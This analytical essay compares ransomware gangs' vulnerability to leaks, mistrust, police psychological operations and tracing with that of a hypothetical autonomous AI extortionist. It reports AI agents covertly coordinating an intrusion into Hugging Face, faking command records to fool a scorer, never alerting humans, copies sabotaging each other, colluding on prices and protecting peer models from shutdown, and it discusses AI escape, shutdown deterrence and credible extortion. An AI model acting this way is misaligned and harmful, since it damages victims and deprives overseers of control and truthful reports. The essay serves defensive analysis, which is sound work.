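| Conti, 2022 | A Ukrainian member or infiltrator | Strong | It dropped its name within three months |
| ALPHV, 2024 | An affiliate it had cheated | Recently disrupted by the FBI | Its leaders kept the money and closed |
| Black Basta, 2025 | Unknown, possibly a member | Failing | It collapsed |
| LockBit, 2025 | An outside hacker | Badly weakened by police | It carried on |

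### Conti and ALPHV

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti's leaders declared their "full support" for the invasion. They softened the statement within hours, but over the next few days an anonymous Twitter account published more than 60,000 of the group's internal messages. The Cipher Brief's *Fighting Back Against the Ransomware Gangs* attributes the leak to Ukrainian members who were furious about the declaration. But CNN interviewed a Ukrainian computer specialist who took credit for the leak and had reportedly been spying on the group. If the specialist was the leaker, the best-known insider leak in ransomware came from an infiltrator rather than an angry member.

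The messages showed Conti's company-like structure and hacking methods, and helped analysts study the group's political protection. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) uses leaked chats to describe "Professor", a senior member who gave Russian military intelligence a list to review and apparently either was an informant for Russia's foreign intelligence service or bribed it.

Conti had abandoned its name by May 2022. According to The Cipher Brief, members no longer trusted one another, and victims stopped paying because they feared breaking sanctions. Conti's declaration of support for Russia might have scared off victims even without the leaks. The group also kept working for a while after the leaks, and attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry in April. Former members soon reappeared in Black Basta and other groups.

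ALPHV shut down after a theft, without any leak of its internal files. In February 2024 an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States. The company's owner, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million in bitcoin. An affiliate who went by "notchy" then complained on RAMP, a forum where ransomware groups recruited, that ALPHV had kept all the money. Notchy pointed to the payment address, so outsiders could check that the money had arrived. ALPHV's leaders put a fake police seizure notice on their site and disappeared.

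The FBI had disrupted ALPHV that December, and its leaders may already have wanted to quit. The quarrel also hurt the victim. The affiliate claimed to have kept the stolen data, and in April a newer group, RansomHub, demanded a second ransom for it. An AI that did its own break-ins would have no partner who might keep the data after being cheated, so victims might find its promise to delete the data slightly easier to believe.

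### Black Basta and LockBit

Black Basta reportedly took more than $100 million in its first year and a half. By late 2024 its attacks had slowed, important members had left to start rival groups, and those who stayed were arguing about targets. One argument followed an attack on the American hospital chain Ascension in May 2024. The hacker responsible, "gg", wrote that he could not live with having hurt patients, and got the group to stop attacking hospitals.

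In February 2025 somebody using the name ExploitWhispers published nearly 200,000 of the group's messages, saying the group had crossed a line by hacking Russian banks. The leaker could have been an angry member or someone acting for the Russian state. Defenders got wallet addresses, working methods and a list of 62 software flaws the members had discussed. Recorded Future also found mentions in the messages of detentions and searches of Conti members, many of which the press had never reported. The Cipher Brief concludes that the leak sped up a collapse that had already begun.

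The LockBit leak came from outside the group. In early May 2025 a hacker who claimed to be from Prague broke into its management panel, left a message telling people not to commit crime, and published the database, which covered just over four months of activity. *Inside LockBit* describes 75 user accounts with unencrypted passwords, contact details, Bitcoin addresses and 208 negotiation chats, many without any reply from the victim. Judging by usernames, at least seven affiliates had stayed with LockBit after Operation Cronos, even though police had told affiliates that they knew their identities.

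LockBit's revenue had already fallen by almost 80% after that operation, so the leak cannot explain its decline. The group also survived the leak. Rapid7's *The Post-RAMP Era* (2026) found that LockBit had kept a presence on a criminal forum since September 2025. The hacker needed only a badly protected server, not a traitor inside the gang, so an AI that kept its chats and payment addresses on such a server could have them leaked in the same way.

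### Why gangs cannot keep secrets

A gang has to hire people and trust them with secrets. Affiliates need logins, negotiators need access to the chats, and somebody has to look after the money. Any of them can become angry, take a bribe or panic, and the gang can't take disputes to court. More members mean more chances of betrayal. If each of LockBit's 194 affiliates had a 1% chance of informing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would inform would be 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁴, or about 86%.

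Criminals know this, so suspicion can do damage even when nobody has informed. After the FBI seized the RAMP forum on 28 January 2026, some users accused its administrator, "Stallman", of working with the authorities, and others wondered whether the seizure was staged. Screenshots apparently from the forum's database also circulated. Several former members said parts looked genuine, while Stallman called them fakes. There was also a rumour that RAMP had been a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract and watch criminals, but Rapid7 knows of no public evidence for that.

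Criminals kept meeting despite the mistrust, but they moved to other forums. A new forum called T1erOne admits people who have a record on other forums or pay $450, and the ransomware group Qilin soon advertised there. Another group, DragonForce, joined an existing open forum on the day RAMP went offline. Stricter vetting probably makes recruitment slower and more expensive. It also makes the criminals harder to watch, so police who spread mistrust may see less of what they do.

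### Would copies of an AI betray each other?

An AI extortionist could start more copies of itself instead of recruiting people. The copies wouldn't have salaries to argue about or prison sentences to bargain down. But a language model's behavior depends on its instructions and on what it reads while working, so two copies of the same model can end up with different aims.

The best evidence on this is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated it at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the tasks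 were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and began leaving messages there in folder names. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about how the test was scored.

Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in, although many had written in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused entirely, because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen logins but would not reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. When one agent asked on the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

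No agent told a human what the others were doing. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered it, and each time the agent dropped the idea. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one. On 27 June, during an earlier round of similar activity, a security monitoring tool, not an agent, had raised an alarm. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

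Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to help the rest. Agents organising experiments on the scoring system recruited others to run them, even when this would almost certainly make the recruit fail its own task. One recruit, which still had a very large budget, hesitated but agreed after others pressed it. Few ransomware affiliates would probably do the same for an operator.

The case probably overstates how loyal copies would be in general. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the ones most likely to object may never have seen it. OpenAI also thinks that training agents to work under other agents made them more willing to follow the group. And nobody offered these agents a way to report or a reason to do it, whereas police deliberately offer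 criminals both.

The chance of betrayal rises with the size of a gang if each member decides independently, but it may not rise with the number of AI copies, because copies of a model often make the same choice. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name. If every copy would make the same decision about informing, and there is a 1% chance that they would inform, the chance of betrayal stays at 1% however many copies there are. But if a defender found an argument that persuaded one copy to inform, it might persuade them all.

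### Different instructions and different models

Copies of an AI model can turn on each other when their instructions conflict. Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language. The copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as someone else's.

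How these fights ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 trials with each. With Mythos 5, a recent model, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had already locked the others out. Most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In many of the truces, the copies apologised, cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. That is the closest parallel in these studies to a gang member going to the police. But the copies had an innocent task and were asking for help with a confused assignment, and copies committing extortion would have less reason to do so.

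An AI extortionist could avoid such fights by giving its copies compatible instructions. Using several models is riskier, because one might refuse work that another accepts. In the Hugging Face attack, about 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, and this mixture did not split the group. But this is limited evidence, because both models came from OpenAI and might have shared much of their training.

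AI agents with separate interests don't necessarily feud. In an Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices exactly by using a public list. Independent AI agents might therefore cooperate in a crime as long as all of them profited, as human gangs do until money runs short or a member takes too much.

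### Do models report other models?

Tests of whistleblowing have mostly measured how a model responds to serious harm rather than whether it would inform on another agent in the same operation. SnitchBench, for example, measures how often an agent contacts government authorities or the media after seeing evidence of great harm. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) cites it among evaluations showing that agents can blow the whistle. A model that sometimes reports a company might also report another AI, but not necessarily.

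The most relevant results on how models treat other models are discouraging. Every model tested in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, took some improper step to protect another model. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes models that inflated a weaker model's scores to save it from shutdown, or copied its files to another server, although the prompt had not mentioned protecting anyone. But a model that would protect a peer from deletion might still report one that was extorting a hospital.

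Developers could try to train models to report other agents, and *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle. This might help if an extortionist relied on a company's model or hired other people's agents. It would help much less against an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. An extortionist could retrain such a model not to report, or choose one that never does.

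### Agents as witnesses

Even if copies of an AI never inform on each other, they can leave unusually good evidence. At OpenAI, the investigators had a dump of the message board containing about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files. The original Conti leak had about as many messages, but the agents wrote nearly all of theirs in under a week. The investigators also had transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. They could identify the agent that set up the board and the one that found working Hugging Face logins, and they could often read why an agent had joined the attack, in more detail than chats between criminals usually provide.

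The agents faked records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts, to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly expected to read them. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed better ones. They also had far too much to read, and used about $400,000 worth of AI to get through it in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of this reading. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying about what it read, but were not confident that they would have.

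Access is a bigger problem, because OpenAI ran the agents and could hand over their transcripts, whereas an autonomous AI extortionist would keep its own. Investigators sometimes find such records anyway. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a criminal who had installed both AI agents on somebody else's server. The server's owner copied the criminal's files, including the prompts, the tools used and the model's reasoning, before cleaning the machine. A careful AI could encrypt or delete its logs, but it would have trouble running a long operation without notes, because a language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. At Hugging Face, the agent that started the board passed a file of its findings to a successor before its own budget ran out.

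Copies also need to know that a message comes from another copy. Anyone with access to the agents' board could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had impersonated another by accident. Within about an hour, agents began signing messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages in all. Signing is a quicker defence against infiltration than a $450 entry fee, but it was imperfect, since one agent acted on a signature without checking it. An investigator who got into such a channel early might be able to give orders as well as read messages.

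An AI that worked only through copies of itself would probably escape most of the danger that gangs face from leaks and feuds. Investigators could learn more from its records than from an informer, but only after finding the right machine, whereas an informer can come forward before the police know where to look. The AI would become vulnerable to informers if it hired people, for instance to launder its money.

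## Do psychological operations work only on human fear and pride?

Psychological operations work largely on criminals' fear and pride, but they can also weaken victims' belief that paying will help. An extortionist with no feelings depends on victims believing this as much as any gang does. Police used both approaches against LockBit in Operation Cronos.

### How the police staged Cronos

On 19 February 2024 police used a banner on LockBit's leak site to tell visitors to come back at 11:30 the next morning. Sentsova and DiMaggio report in *LockBit Takedown & Operation Cronos* that the site then looked almost the same as before, but the cards that normally named victims held police announcements about arrests, decryption keys, seized chats and traced payments. The police released some announcements at once and scheduled the rest over the next four days, copying the countdowns LockBit had used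 to threaten its victims.

When affiliates logged in to LockBit's portal, it showed each of them a message with their username and a list of what the police now had, including the chats, the victims that affiliate had attacked and the sums extorted, according to TechRadar's *LockBit registered nearly 200 "affiliates" over the past two years*. The police also published the affiliates' usernames.

On one card, the police promised to reveal on 23 February who the group's leader, "LockBitSupp", really was. That day they gave no name, but they said they knew where he lived and what car he drove, and implied that he had been cooperating with them. In early May the police brought the seized site back with new messages, and LockBit's staff replied that the police were lying, according to Security Affairs' *Law enforcement seized LockBit site again*. Two days later the police named him as Khoroshev.

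Some of the material mattered more to victims. LockBit's servers still held data from companies that had paid to have it deleted, and the National Crime Agency later said the group did not routinely delete data after payment. The agency also found that the decryption tool had failed for some victims who paid. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologised, provided the tool for free and said it had expelled the affiliate responsible, but the affiliate stayed, built 127 attacks and negotiated with 50 victims.

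The campaign clearly bothered LockBitSupp. In a March 2024 interview that Kello and Harknett quote in their chapter for MacColl and colleagues, he said the police "were trying to inflict maximum reputational damage to make me stop working".

### The fall from 194 affiliates to 69

In May 2024 the National Crime Agency said that the number of active LockBit affiliates had fallen to 69 since February. That is 64% fewer than the 194 it had identified on the group's systems. The agency made the count itself and did not publish its method.

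The two numbers probably don't measure the same thing. The 194 are everyone the agency found to have used the service up to February 2024, and TechRadar reports that 187 affiliates had registered over the previous two years. Some had presumably left long before the police acted, and 46 had never built an attack. If "active" means having built an attack, the number of active affiliates fell from at most 148 to 69, a drop of at most 53%. If "active" means having negotiated with a victim, the number fell from at most 119 to 69, a drop of at most 42%.

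Other counts also show a decline. Intel 471 recorded 154 victims claimed by LockBit between its return in late February and mid-May, down from 268 in the same period of 2023. Even 154 is too high, because LockBit was padding its list. The security company Duo reports that Trend Micro, another security company, looked at 95 victims posted after the operation and found that over two-thirds came from earlier attacks. A further 10% had recently appeared on other groups' sites.

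It is much harder to say that fear or shame caused the decline, because affiliates had also lost the system they used to build attacks, some had lost their own servers, and police had frozen more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. Even before the operation, two leading Russian-language crime forums had banned LockBitSupp on 30 January after a member complained, so he had fewer places to recruit or reassure affiliates.

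Affiliates who left LockBit did not necessarily give up crime. Tim Mitchell of the security company Secureworks told Computer Weekly that they moved to other schemes or began working independently. Even an affiliate who felt no fear and cared only about money would have had good reason to leave a service whose records the police had just obtained.

### The case for ridicule

Pappa, in *The Psychology Behind “Trolling” Ransomware Gangs*, makes a detailed case for mocking criminals, based partly on nearly six years as an FBI profiler. Attackers depend on their reputation, so they find insults hard to ignore. Psychologists have found that people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and Pappa thinks this applies to reputation too. Answering an insult uses up the offender's attention and may keep him talking. Jokes also spread further than press releases. Hints that a leader has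 cooperated with police leave affiliates unsure whom to trust.

Pappa recalls attackers who kept talking to the FBI after it had ridiculed them, apparently to defend their reputations, but admits that these examples are anecdotal and the effect is hard to measure. Pappa also cites some contrary evidence that people are less averse to losses when they win and lose repeatedly, as ransomware criminals do. Pappa believes that losing a reputation is different from losing a ransom, but offers no data to support this.

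Ridicule could also backfire. Sentsova and DiMaggio admired the campaign, but expected LockBitSupp to want revenge and to push affiliates towards hospitals and governments. An AI that did not care what criminals thought of it would be harder to distract or provoke with ridicule.

Trend Micro's Christopher Boyton thinks undermining LockBit's business did more lasting damage than a technical takedown would have. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future was more cautious. He called this kind of operation "the next best thing" to a complete shutdown, which would have needed Russia's help. A month later, he pointed out that the remaining affiliates were attacking new targets.

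One way to test such claims would be to measure the damage to a group's brand. RUSI's *Measuring Offensive Cyber Effects with Brand Monitoring* proposes a framework for this called MARBLE, with three phases:

- In the first phase, analysts look for immediate shock inside the group, such as a members' chat channel going quiet or its mood changing.
- In the second, they look for members blaming one another or moving to other channels, and for coverage in the trade press.
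- In the third, they look for a loss of credibility outside the group, such as other criminals avoiding it or fewer victims paying.

The cycle then starts again, because bad publicity outside the group puts new pressure on its members. MARBLE is an early proposal, and the article gives no results from using it. The proposal also treats talk and mood as signs of confidence in the brand, although criminals who complain about an operator may keep working for it. If an AI worked alone, there might be no members' chat to watch, and the most useful measure left would be whether victims still paid.

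### Affiliates' trust and victims' trust

An AI that did its own break-ins would not need affiliates to trust it. But like any extortionist, it would need victims to believe that paying would restore their files or keep their data private.

*Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple game to show why. The victim decides whether to pay, and the attacker then decides whether to return the data. Returning it takes the attacker a little work, *c*, and deleting it takes almost none. An attacker with no reputation to protect will therefore take the money and delete the data. A rational victim foresees this and refuses to pay, so the attacker earns nothing.

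Now suppose that keeping the promise raises the attacker's future income by *g*, and breaking it lowers that income by *l*. The attacker does better by returning the data if

*g* − *c* > −*l*, which is the same as *g* + *l* > *c*.

The victim can then expect to get the data back, and will pay any ransom it can afford that is less than the data is worth. The model assumes that victims can find out how the attacker has behaved before, which in practice they can do only roughly. But it does not assume that the attacker has feelings, so it applies equally to a gang and to an AI that seeks money.

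A victim's doubts can cost an extortionist money. Suppose recovery is worth *V* to a victim who believes the attacker's promise with probability *q*. The victim should pay at most *qV*. If *V* is $2 million and *q* is 0.9, that limit is $1.8 million. If police then publish evidence that lowers *q* to 0.3, the limit falls to $0.6 million, even though the attacker still has all its servers and skills.

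The attacker's promise of silence needs a separate calculation. Suppose that $1.5 million of the $2 million comes from getting the files back and $0.5 million from keeping the data private, and that the victim starts out 90% confident of each. Proof that the attacker keeps data after payment might cut the victim's confidence in its silence to 10%. The ceiling would then fall only from $1.8 million to $1.4 million, because the victim still expects a working key. A victim with good backups would be paying almost entirely for silence, so the same proof would remove most of its reason to pay.

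Real victims consider more than this. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Victim decision making during ransomware attacks* (2026) lists influences including the advice they receive, whether they can afford the ransom and whether paying will lead to more attacks. A lower ceiling on what victims will pay doesn't make extortion unprofitable. The AI agents that attacked online retailers cost their owner about $25 per company, and an extortionist with such low costs could still profit from very distrustful victims.

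Some evidence suggests that LockBit's victims became less willing to pay. Gray and colleagues report that the share of compromises ending in payment fell from 54% before Cronos to 11.5% in the panel data leaked in 2025. But the two percentages seem to count different things. The 54% matches the share of affiliates who received a ransom (80 of the 148 who built attacks), while the 11.5% matches the number of ransoms per build aimed at companies (18 ransoms from 156 builds).

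The fall is smaller if affiliates are counted in both periods. In the later period 54 affiliates made builds, and at most 18 of them can have earned the 18 ransoms, so the share who were paid fell from 54% to 33% or less. Those affiliates also had only about four months to get paid, compared with about two years for the earlier ones. Kello and Harknett note that across the whole trade, payments have become smaller and a smaller share of victims pay. They attribute this partly to Cronos, but better backups could also explain it.

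### An experiment in spoiling a market

An online experiment with 392 people provides better evidence on how distrust affects a market. Gallo, Heath and colleagues (2026), in *How to Disrupt a Market*, divided them into groups of three sellers and four buyers, who traded for 20 rounds. In each round, a seller could make up to two goods, of high or regular quality, and could lie about their quality. Buyers saw the advertised quality, the price and the seller's past ratings. They learned the true quality only after paying, and then rated the seller from 1 to 5.

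The researchers tried two kinds of sabotage, separately and together. In the "delivery attack", each purchase had a 20% chance of never arriving, and the buyer was not told why. In the "rating attack", each rating had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one.

Over the last ten rounds, the delivery attack cut sellers' earnings by 63%. It also cut the market's efficiency, the share of possible gains from trade that the group achieved, by 70%, from 29% to 9%. Some of that fall was the value of the missing goods. After adjusting for them, efficiency was still only 13%, because buyers had become wary and sellers sold 18% fewer goods. The rating attack had no significant effect on efficiency, perhaps because buyers relied on their own experience with a seller.

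The delivery attack also raised the largest seller's market share from 41% in an undisturbed market to 59%. A seller with one sale had a 20% chance of disappointing all its customers that round, while a seller with two sales had a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2). An AI that attacked thousands of victims could likewise survive some failures that would ruin a small gang's reputation.

Gallo and colleagues had criminal marketplaces in mind, where the same people repeatedly buy stolen data or malware. A ransomware victim usually pays once and has no past experience of the attacker, so rumours and published records might matter more than the ratings did in the experiment. The delivery attack would also be awkward for police to copy, because secretly making decryption tools fail would sacrifice the files of victims who had already paid. Publishing real failures, as the police did with LockBit, avoids that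 problem.

### Could an AI make victims believe it?

An AI could copy some of the ways gangs get victims to believe them. Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect* reports that LockBit's affiliates would typically decrypt two files for free. This shows that the attacker has a working key, though not that it will hand it over. JadePuffer's agent could not have done this in June 2026 because it had not kept its key.

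A track record is more convincing but takes time to build. Negotiators and insurers deal with many attacks and can tell a new victim which groups keep their promises. In *The Ransomware Trust Paradox*, Smeets argues that gangs also rely on journalists and security companies for publicity, and calls for a code of ethics for such reporting. The first autonomous AI extortionist would quickly become famous worldwide, but whether victims trusted it would depend on what happened to the first ones who paid.

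Technology might reduce the need for trust. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that ransomware becomes more effective if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the data. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to exchange ransoms for decryption keys through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically. Human gangs could use one too. It would not guarantee that the attacker keeps stolen data secret, because nobody can prove that they have destroyed every copy of a file.

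Defenders could attack an AI's credibility much as they attacked LockBit's if they found decryption keys that didn't work, or stolen data that it had kept after promising to delete it. If the AI kept its promises, accurate reporting would help it. Police could lie about its record, but a hospital might then refuse a payment that would have restored its systems, and victims would have less reason to believe the next police announcement.

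An AI with a ruined name could start again under a new one, as gangs do, but it would lose whatever trust it had earned. If it ran many copies under the same name, victims would probably judge them together, so one copy that lost its keys would make the others' promises less believable.

### Demands other than money

An AI might want something other than money from its victims, such as access to a supplier's network, time on their computers or a change in a company's decisions. Belief matters here too, because the victim should comply only if the harm from complying, *C*, is less than *qV*.

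But *C* can understate the harm, because a company that lets an attacker into a customer's network may lose little itself while the customer bears most of the damage. A $600,000 ceiling that rules out a $1 million ransom would not rule out a favour that costs the victim $50,000. Police would also have no ransom to trace or freeze. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* raises a related worry, that AI could let people make credible threats tied to complicated demands.

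Some features of such demands would help defenders. A victim who hands over access gives the attacker a new way to make threats, so the victim has less reason to believe the first demand will be the last. Negotiators have years of experience with ransoms but little with demands like these, so they could offer less reassurance that complying works. It is also harder for an AI to check that a company has really changed a decision than to check that a payment has arrived.

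### Could the threat of shutdown deter an AI?

Deterrence, unlike a shutdown, aims to make an AI decide against extortion. It does not require fear, since a threat can also change the choice of an attacker that only weighs gains and losses. But for a threat of shutdown to work, the AI must prefer to keep running, believe that extortion makes a shutdown more likely, and be able to change its plans.

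*The Law of Stop* (2026) gives the standard reason to expect that preference. An AI can pursue almost any goal better if it is still operating, so AIs with very different goals should all want to avoid being switched off. On this view, shutdown threatens an AI roughly as prison threatens a criminal who wants to spend a fortune.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that an AI has a reason to continue only if it expects a better result, by its own standards, than it would get by stopping. If its task is finished, or if another system can take over, it may lose nothing by stopping. It also doesn't follow from the general argument that any particular trained model has a stable wish to survive.

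An AI that can run as many copies poses a serious problem for deterrence. If it cares about its goal rather than about any one copy, it would not mind losing a copy while others kept pursuing that goal. The agents in the Hugging Face attack behaved a little like this when they gave up their own chance of success to help the group. To deter such an AI, police would have to convince it that they could find nearly all its copies.

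*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) goes further and argues that retaliation could not coerce a powerful AI outside human control, because the AI would be unlikely to share the incentives that deterrence relies on. This is not entirely convincing, since the paper also describes the AI as "self-preserving", and an AI that wants to survive has something to lose. The paper's point about replication is stronger, because an AI with many copies and its own computing power might see little danger in retaliation even if it very much wanted to survive.

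A threat of shutdown would also be useless against some AIs by design. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Vincent Conitzer proposes building an AI whose main goal is to be shut down, so that if it became dangerously capable, it would use its abilities to switch itself off. Telling such an AI that extortion would get it shut down would give it a reason to commit extortion.

Even an AI that wants to survive needs assurance that behaving well will let it survive. LockBit's affiliates could hope that police would lose interest in them if they stopped. But governments would probably try to shut down an escaped AI whether or not it extorted anyone, and an AI that expected this would lose little by attacking. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats halting an AI as a loss to both sides that a credible promise could avoid, but it is hard to see how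 either side could make such a promise credible after an escape.

The threat is therefore more likely to work on an AI that is still under its developer's control. Such an AI has a legitimate role to lose, and the developer can reward good behavior by leaving it running. But the threat might teach it to hide its misbehavior.

Penalties could still reduce extortion by AIs that do not respond to threats. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share of their resources to humans, while misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors catch some misaligned variants and confiscate part of their resources. Misaligned variants spread only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the share confiscated, is smaller than the share aligned variants give up.

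Suppose aligned variants give up 20% and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones. The monitors then have to take more than 40% of what the caught variants hold, because a 40% penalty on half of the misaligned variants averages out to 20%. The penalty would work even if no AI understood the threat, since penalised variants would grow more slowly. But if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, they catch fewer offenders as misalignment spreads, and past a tipping point the misaligned variants take over.

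## Were criminals caught through carelessness or through contact they could not avoid?

Carelessness helped investigators identify the founder of AlphaBay, a dark-web market, and the couple who laundered bitcoin stolen from the exchange Bitfinex. Much less evidence has been published about Khoroshev, who led the ransomware group LockBit, and the teenager accused of running another, KillSec, and it does not explain how police found either of them. These cases show that mistakes can give criminals away, but not that a criminal who made none would be safe.

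An avoidable error is an act the criminal business did not need, such as using an old email address, boasting, buying luxuries or holidaying in a country where the criminal could be arrested. A necessary contact is a dealing that the crime requires. An extortionist has to rent servers, talk to victims, receive payments and convert the money into something useful, and most also deal with partners. An AI would probably avoid many of the errors, but it would still need most of the contacts.

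Carelessness and unavoidable contact are often mixed together. For example, a market has to send messages to its customers, but including its founder's private address in them is careless. To separate the two, we can ask in each case whether investigators would also have found an operator that made no mistakes and bought nothing for itself.

### Email addresses and gift cards

Over two years, undercover investigators bought drugs, a card-skimming device and 46 fake driver's licences on AlphaBay, according to The Daily Beast. The purchases did not reveal who ran the site, because it hid its administrators behind anonymising networks. In December 2016, investigators learned that the site's welcome emails from two years earlier had contained the personal Hotmail address of its founder, Alexandre Cazes. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup* reports that Cazes had used the same address, nicknames and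 company name on other websites. Thai police arrested him at his home in Bangkok in July 2017, according to a case summary by the UN's crime office, UNODC.

Customers' transactions supplied most of the material for the indictment, but investigators got Cazes's name from the email address. An operator who made no mistakes would still have left plenty of evidence of crime, but might have stayed anonymous. Cazes's private wealth later gave prosecutors something to confiscate, but there is no sign that it helped to identify him. DEA's *AlphaBay, The Largest Online ‘dark Market,’ Shut Down* (2017) describes a claim on assets that he and his wife held in Thailand, Cyprus, Liechtenstein and Antigua and Barbuda.

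The Bitfinex case is harder to classify. Thieves took bitcoin from the exchange in 2016, and most of it stayed in one wallet for more than five years. Investigators traced stolen coins to accounts controlled by a married couple in New York, Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan, according to a statement of facts from the US Department of Justice. Fox Business' *A crucial clue in the $4.5 billion Bitcoin heist* emphasizes another lead, a $500 Walmart gift card. Investigators linked it and more than a dozen others, including cards for Uber and PlayStation, to the couple's email and cloud accounts.

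Investigators used a search warrant to obtain an encrypted file from Lichtenstein's cloud storage, and they decrypted it in January 2022. It listed 2,000 cryptocurrency addresses with the private keys needed to spend from them. Investigators used the keys to seize about 95,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion. The US Department of Justice later announced that Lichtenstein and his co-defendant had pleaded guilty.

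The couple could have done without the gift cards, and they did not have to keep the keys in an account that a court could order a company to open. But anyone who wants to use stolen money has to move it. If the couple had spent it only on computers, investigators would have had no Walmart card to follow, but they would still have had accounts to trace. An AI paying for its own servers would also leave accounts to trace.

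The case of a suspected member of Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young, English-speaking hackers, also involved gift cards, which paid for food deliveries. A delivery needs an address, but an AI doesn't need food, so it would not leave this kind of evidence.

### Travel and boasting

Travel can expose a suspect to arrest, but it doesn't explain how police identified him. US authorities arrested Ruslan Astamirov, an alleged LockBit affiliate, in Arizona in June 2023, according to NTD. The US Department of Justice's (2024) indictment of Khoroshev describes Astamirov as a resident of Russia, where American police could not have arrested him. His trip to the US probably wasn't what first linked him to LockBit.

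Identifying a suspect who stays in Russia often does not lead to an arrest. In 2025 German police announced that four alleged members of Trickbot, a gang closely tied to Conti, were on the EU's most-wanted list. By that October, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of the four. Russia's protection is selective, though. German police had named another alleged member, Fyodor Andreev, in May 2024, and Russian media reported his arrest that July. For those whom Russia does protect, a Western warrant mostly makes foreign travel dangerous, which is a real penalty for a person with money to enjoy but would not affect an AI.

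No published evidence shows that Khoroshev's well-known boasting helped police find him. He offered a reward to anyone who could identify him, and $1,000 to people who got a tattoo of LockBit's logo. According to the indictment, he paid several of those with tattoos. He made these payments only for publicity, and each one gave investigators another transfer to trace and another person to question.

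A gang that relies on affiliates, however, needs some publicity to attract them. The Gentlemen, which Krebs on Security (2026) ranks as the second most active ransomware gang by number of victims, recruited hackers by promising them 90% of each ransom. Its administrator shared a graphic on a criminal forum in May 2026, and by June Krebs on Security had published clues to the administrator's real identity. An AI that did its own break-ins would not need to recruit, so it could avoid this exposure.

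### LockBit's leader

Khoroshev looks very careless in hindsight. Krebs on Security (2024) began with an email address that the US Treasury had published when it imposed sanctions on him. That address led to a website registered in his name, and the phone number in its records led to a second website. An email account at the second site shared a password with another address, which had been used to register more than a dozen accounts on Russian crime forums under the nickname "NeroWolfe". Somebody had also used that address in 2011 to open a social media account in Khoroshev's full name.

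But Krebs was working backwards from a name that governments had already announced. NeroWolfe's accounts became inactive in 2016. The indictment alleges that Khoroshev returned in 2019 as "Putinkrab" and later became LockBitSupp, and Krebs found no obvious connection between Putinkrab and the older accounts. If the indictment is right, police identified Khoroshev even though he had learned from his mistakes and started again with a clean identity.

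Krebs suspects that the governments are withholding evidence, probably including payment records. The sanctions documents list only one cryptocurrency address, and the experts Krebs consulted saw no obvious link between it and Khoroshev. According to the indictment, he received at least $100 million as his share of ransoms and spent some of it on LockBit's infrastructure. He could not have run the business without receiving and spending money, so if investigators identified him through payments, an operator who made no mistakes would have run the same risk.

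Police could also have learned about Khoroshev from the people who worked with him. The US Department of Justice charged Panev, a dual Russian and Israeli national, as a LockBit developer, and investigators found credentials for LockBit's control panel. The department also alleges that Panev exchanged messages with LockBit's administrator on a criminal forum. A developer needs credentials and instructions, so this evidence would exist even if nobody had boasted or bought a car. Panev was charged after Khoroshev, so his case cannot explain how police first identified Khoroshev, but it shows how much evidence ordinary cooperation creates.

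### KillSec

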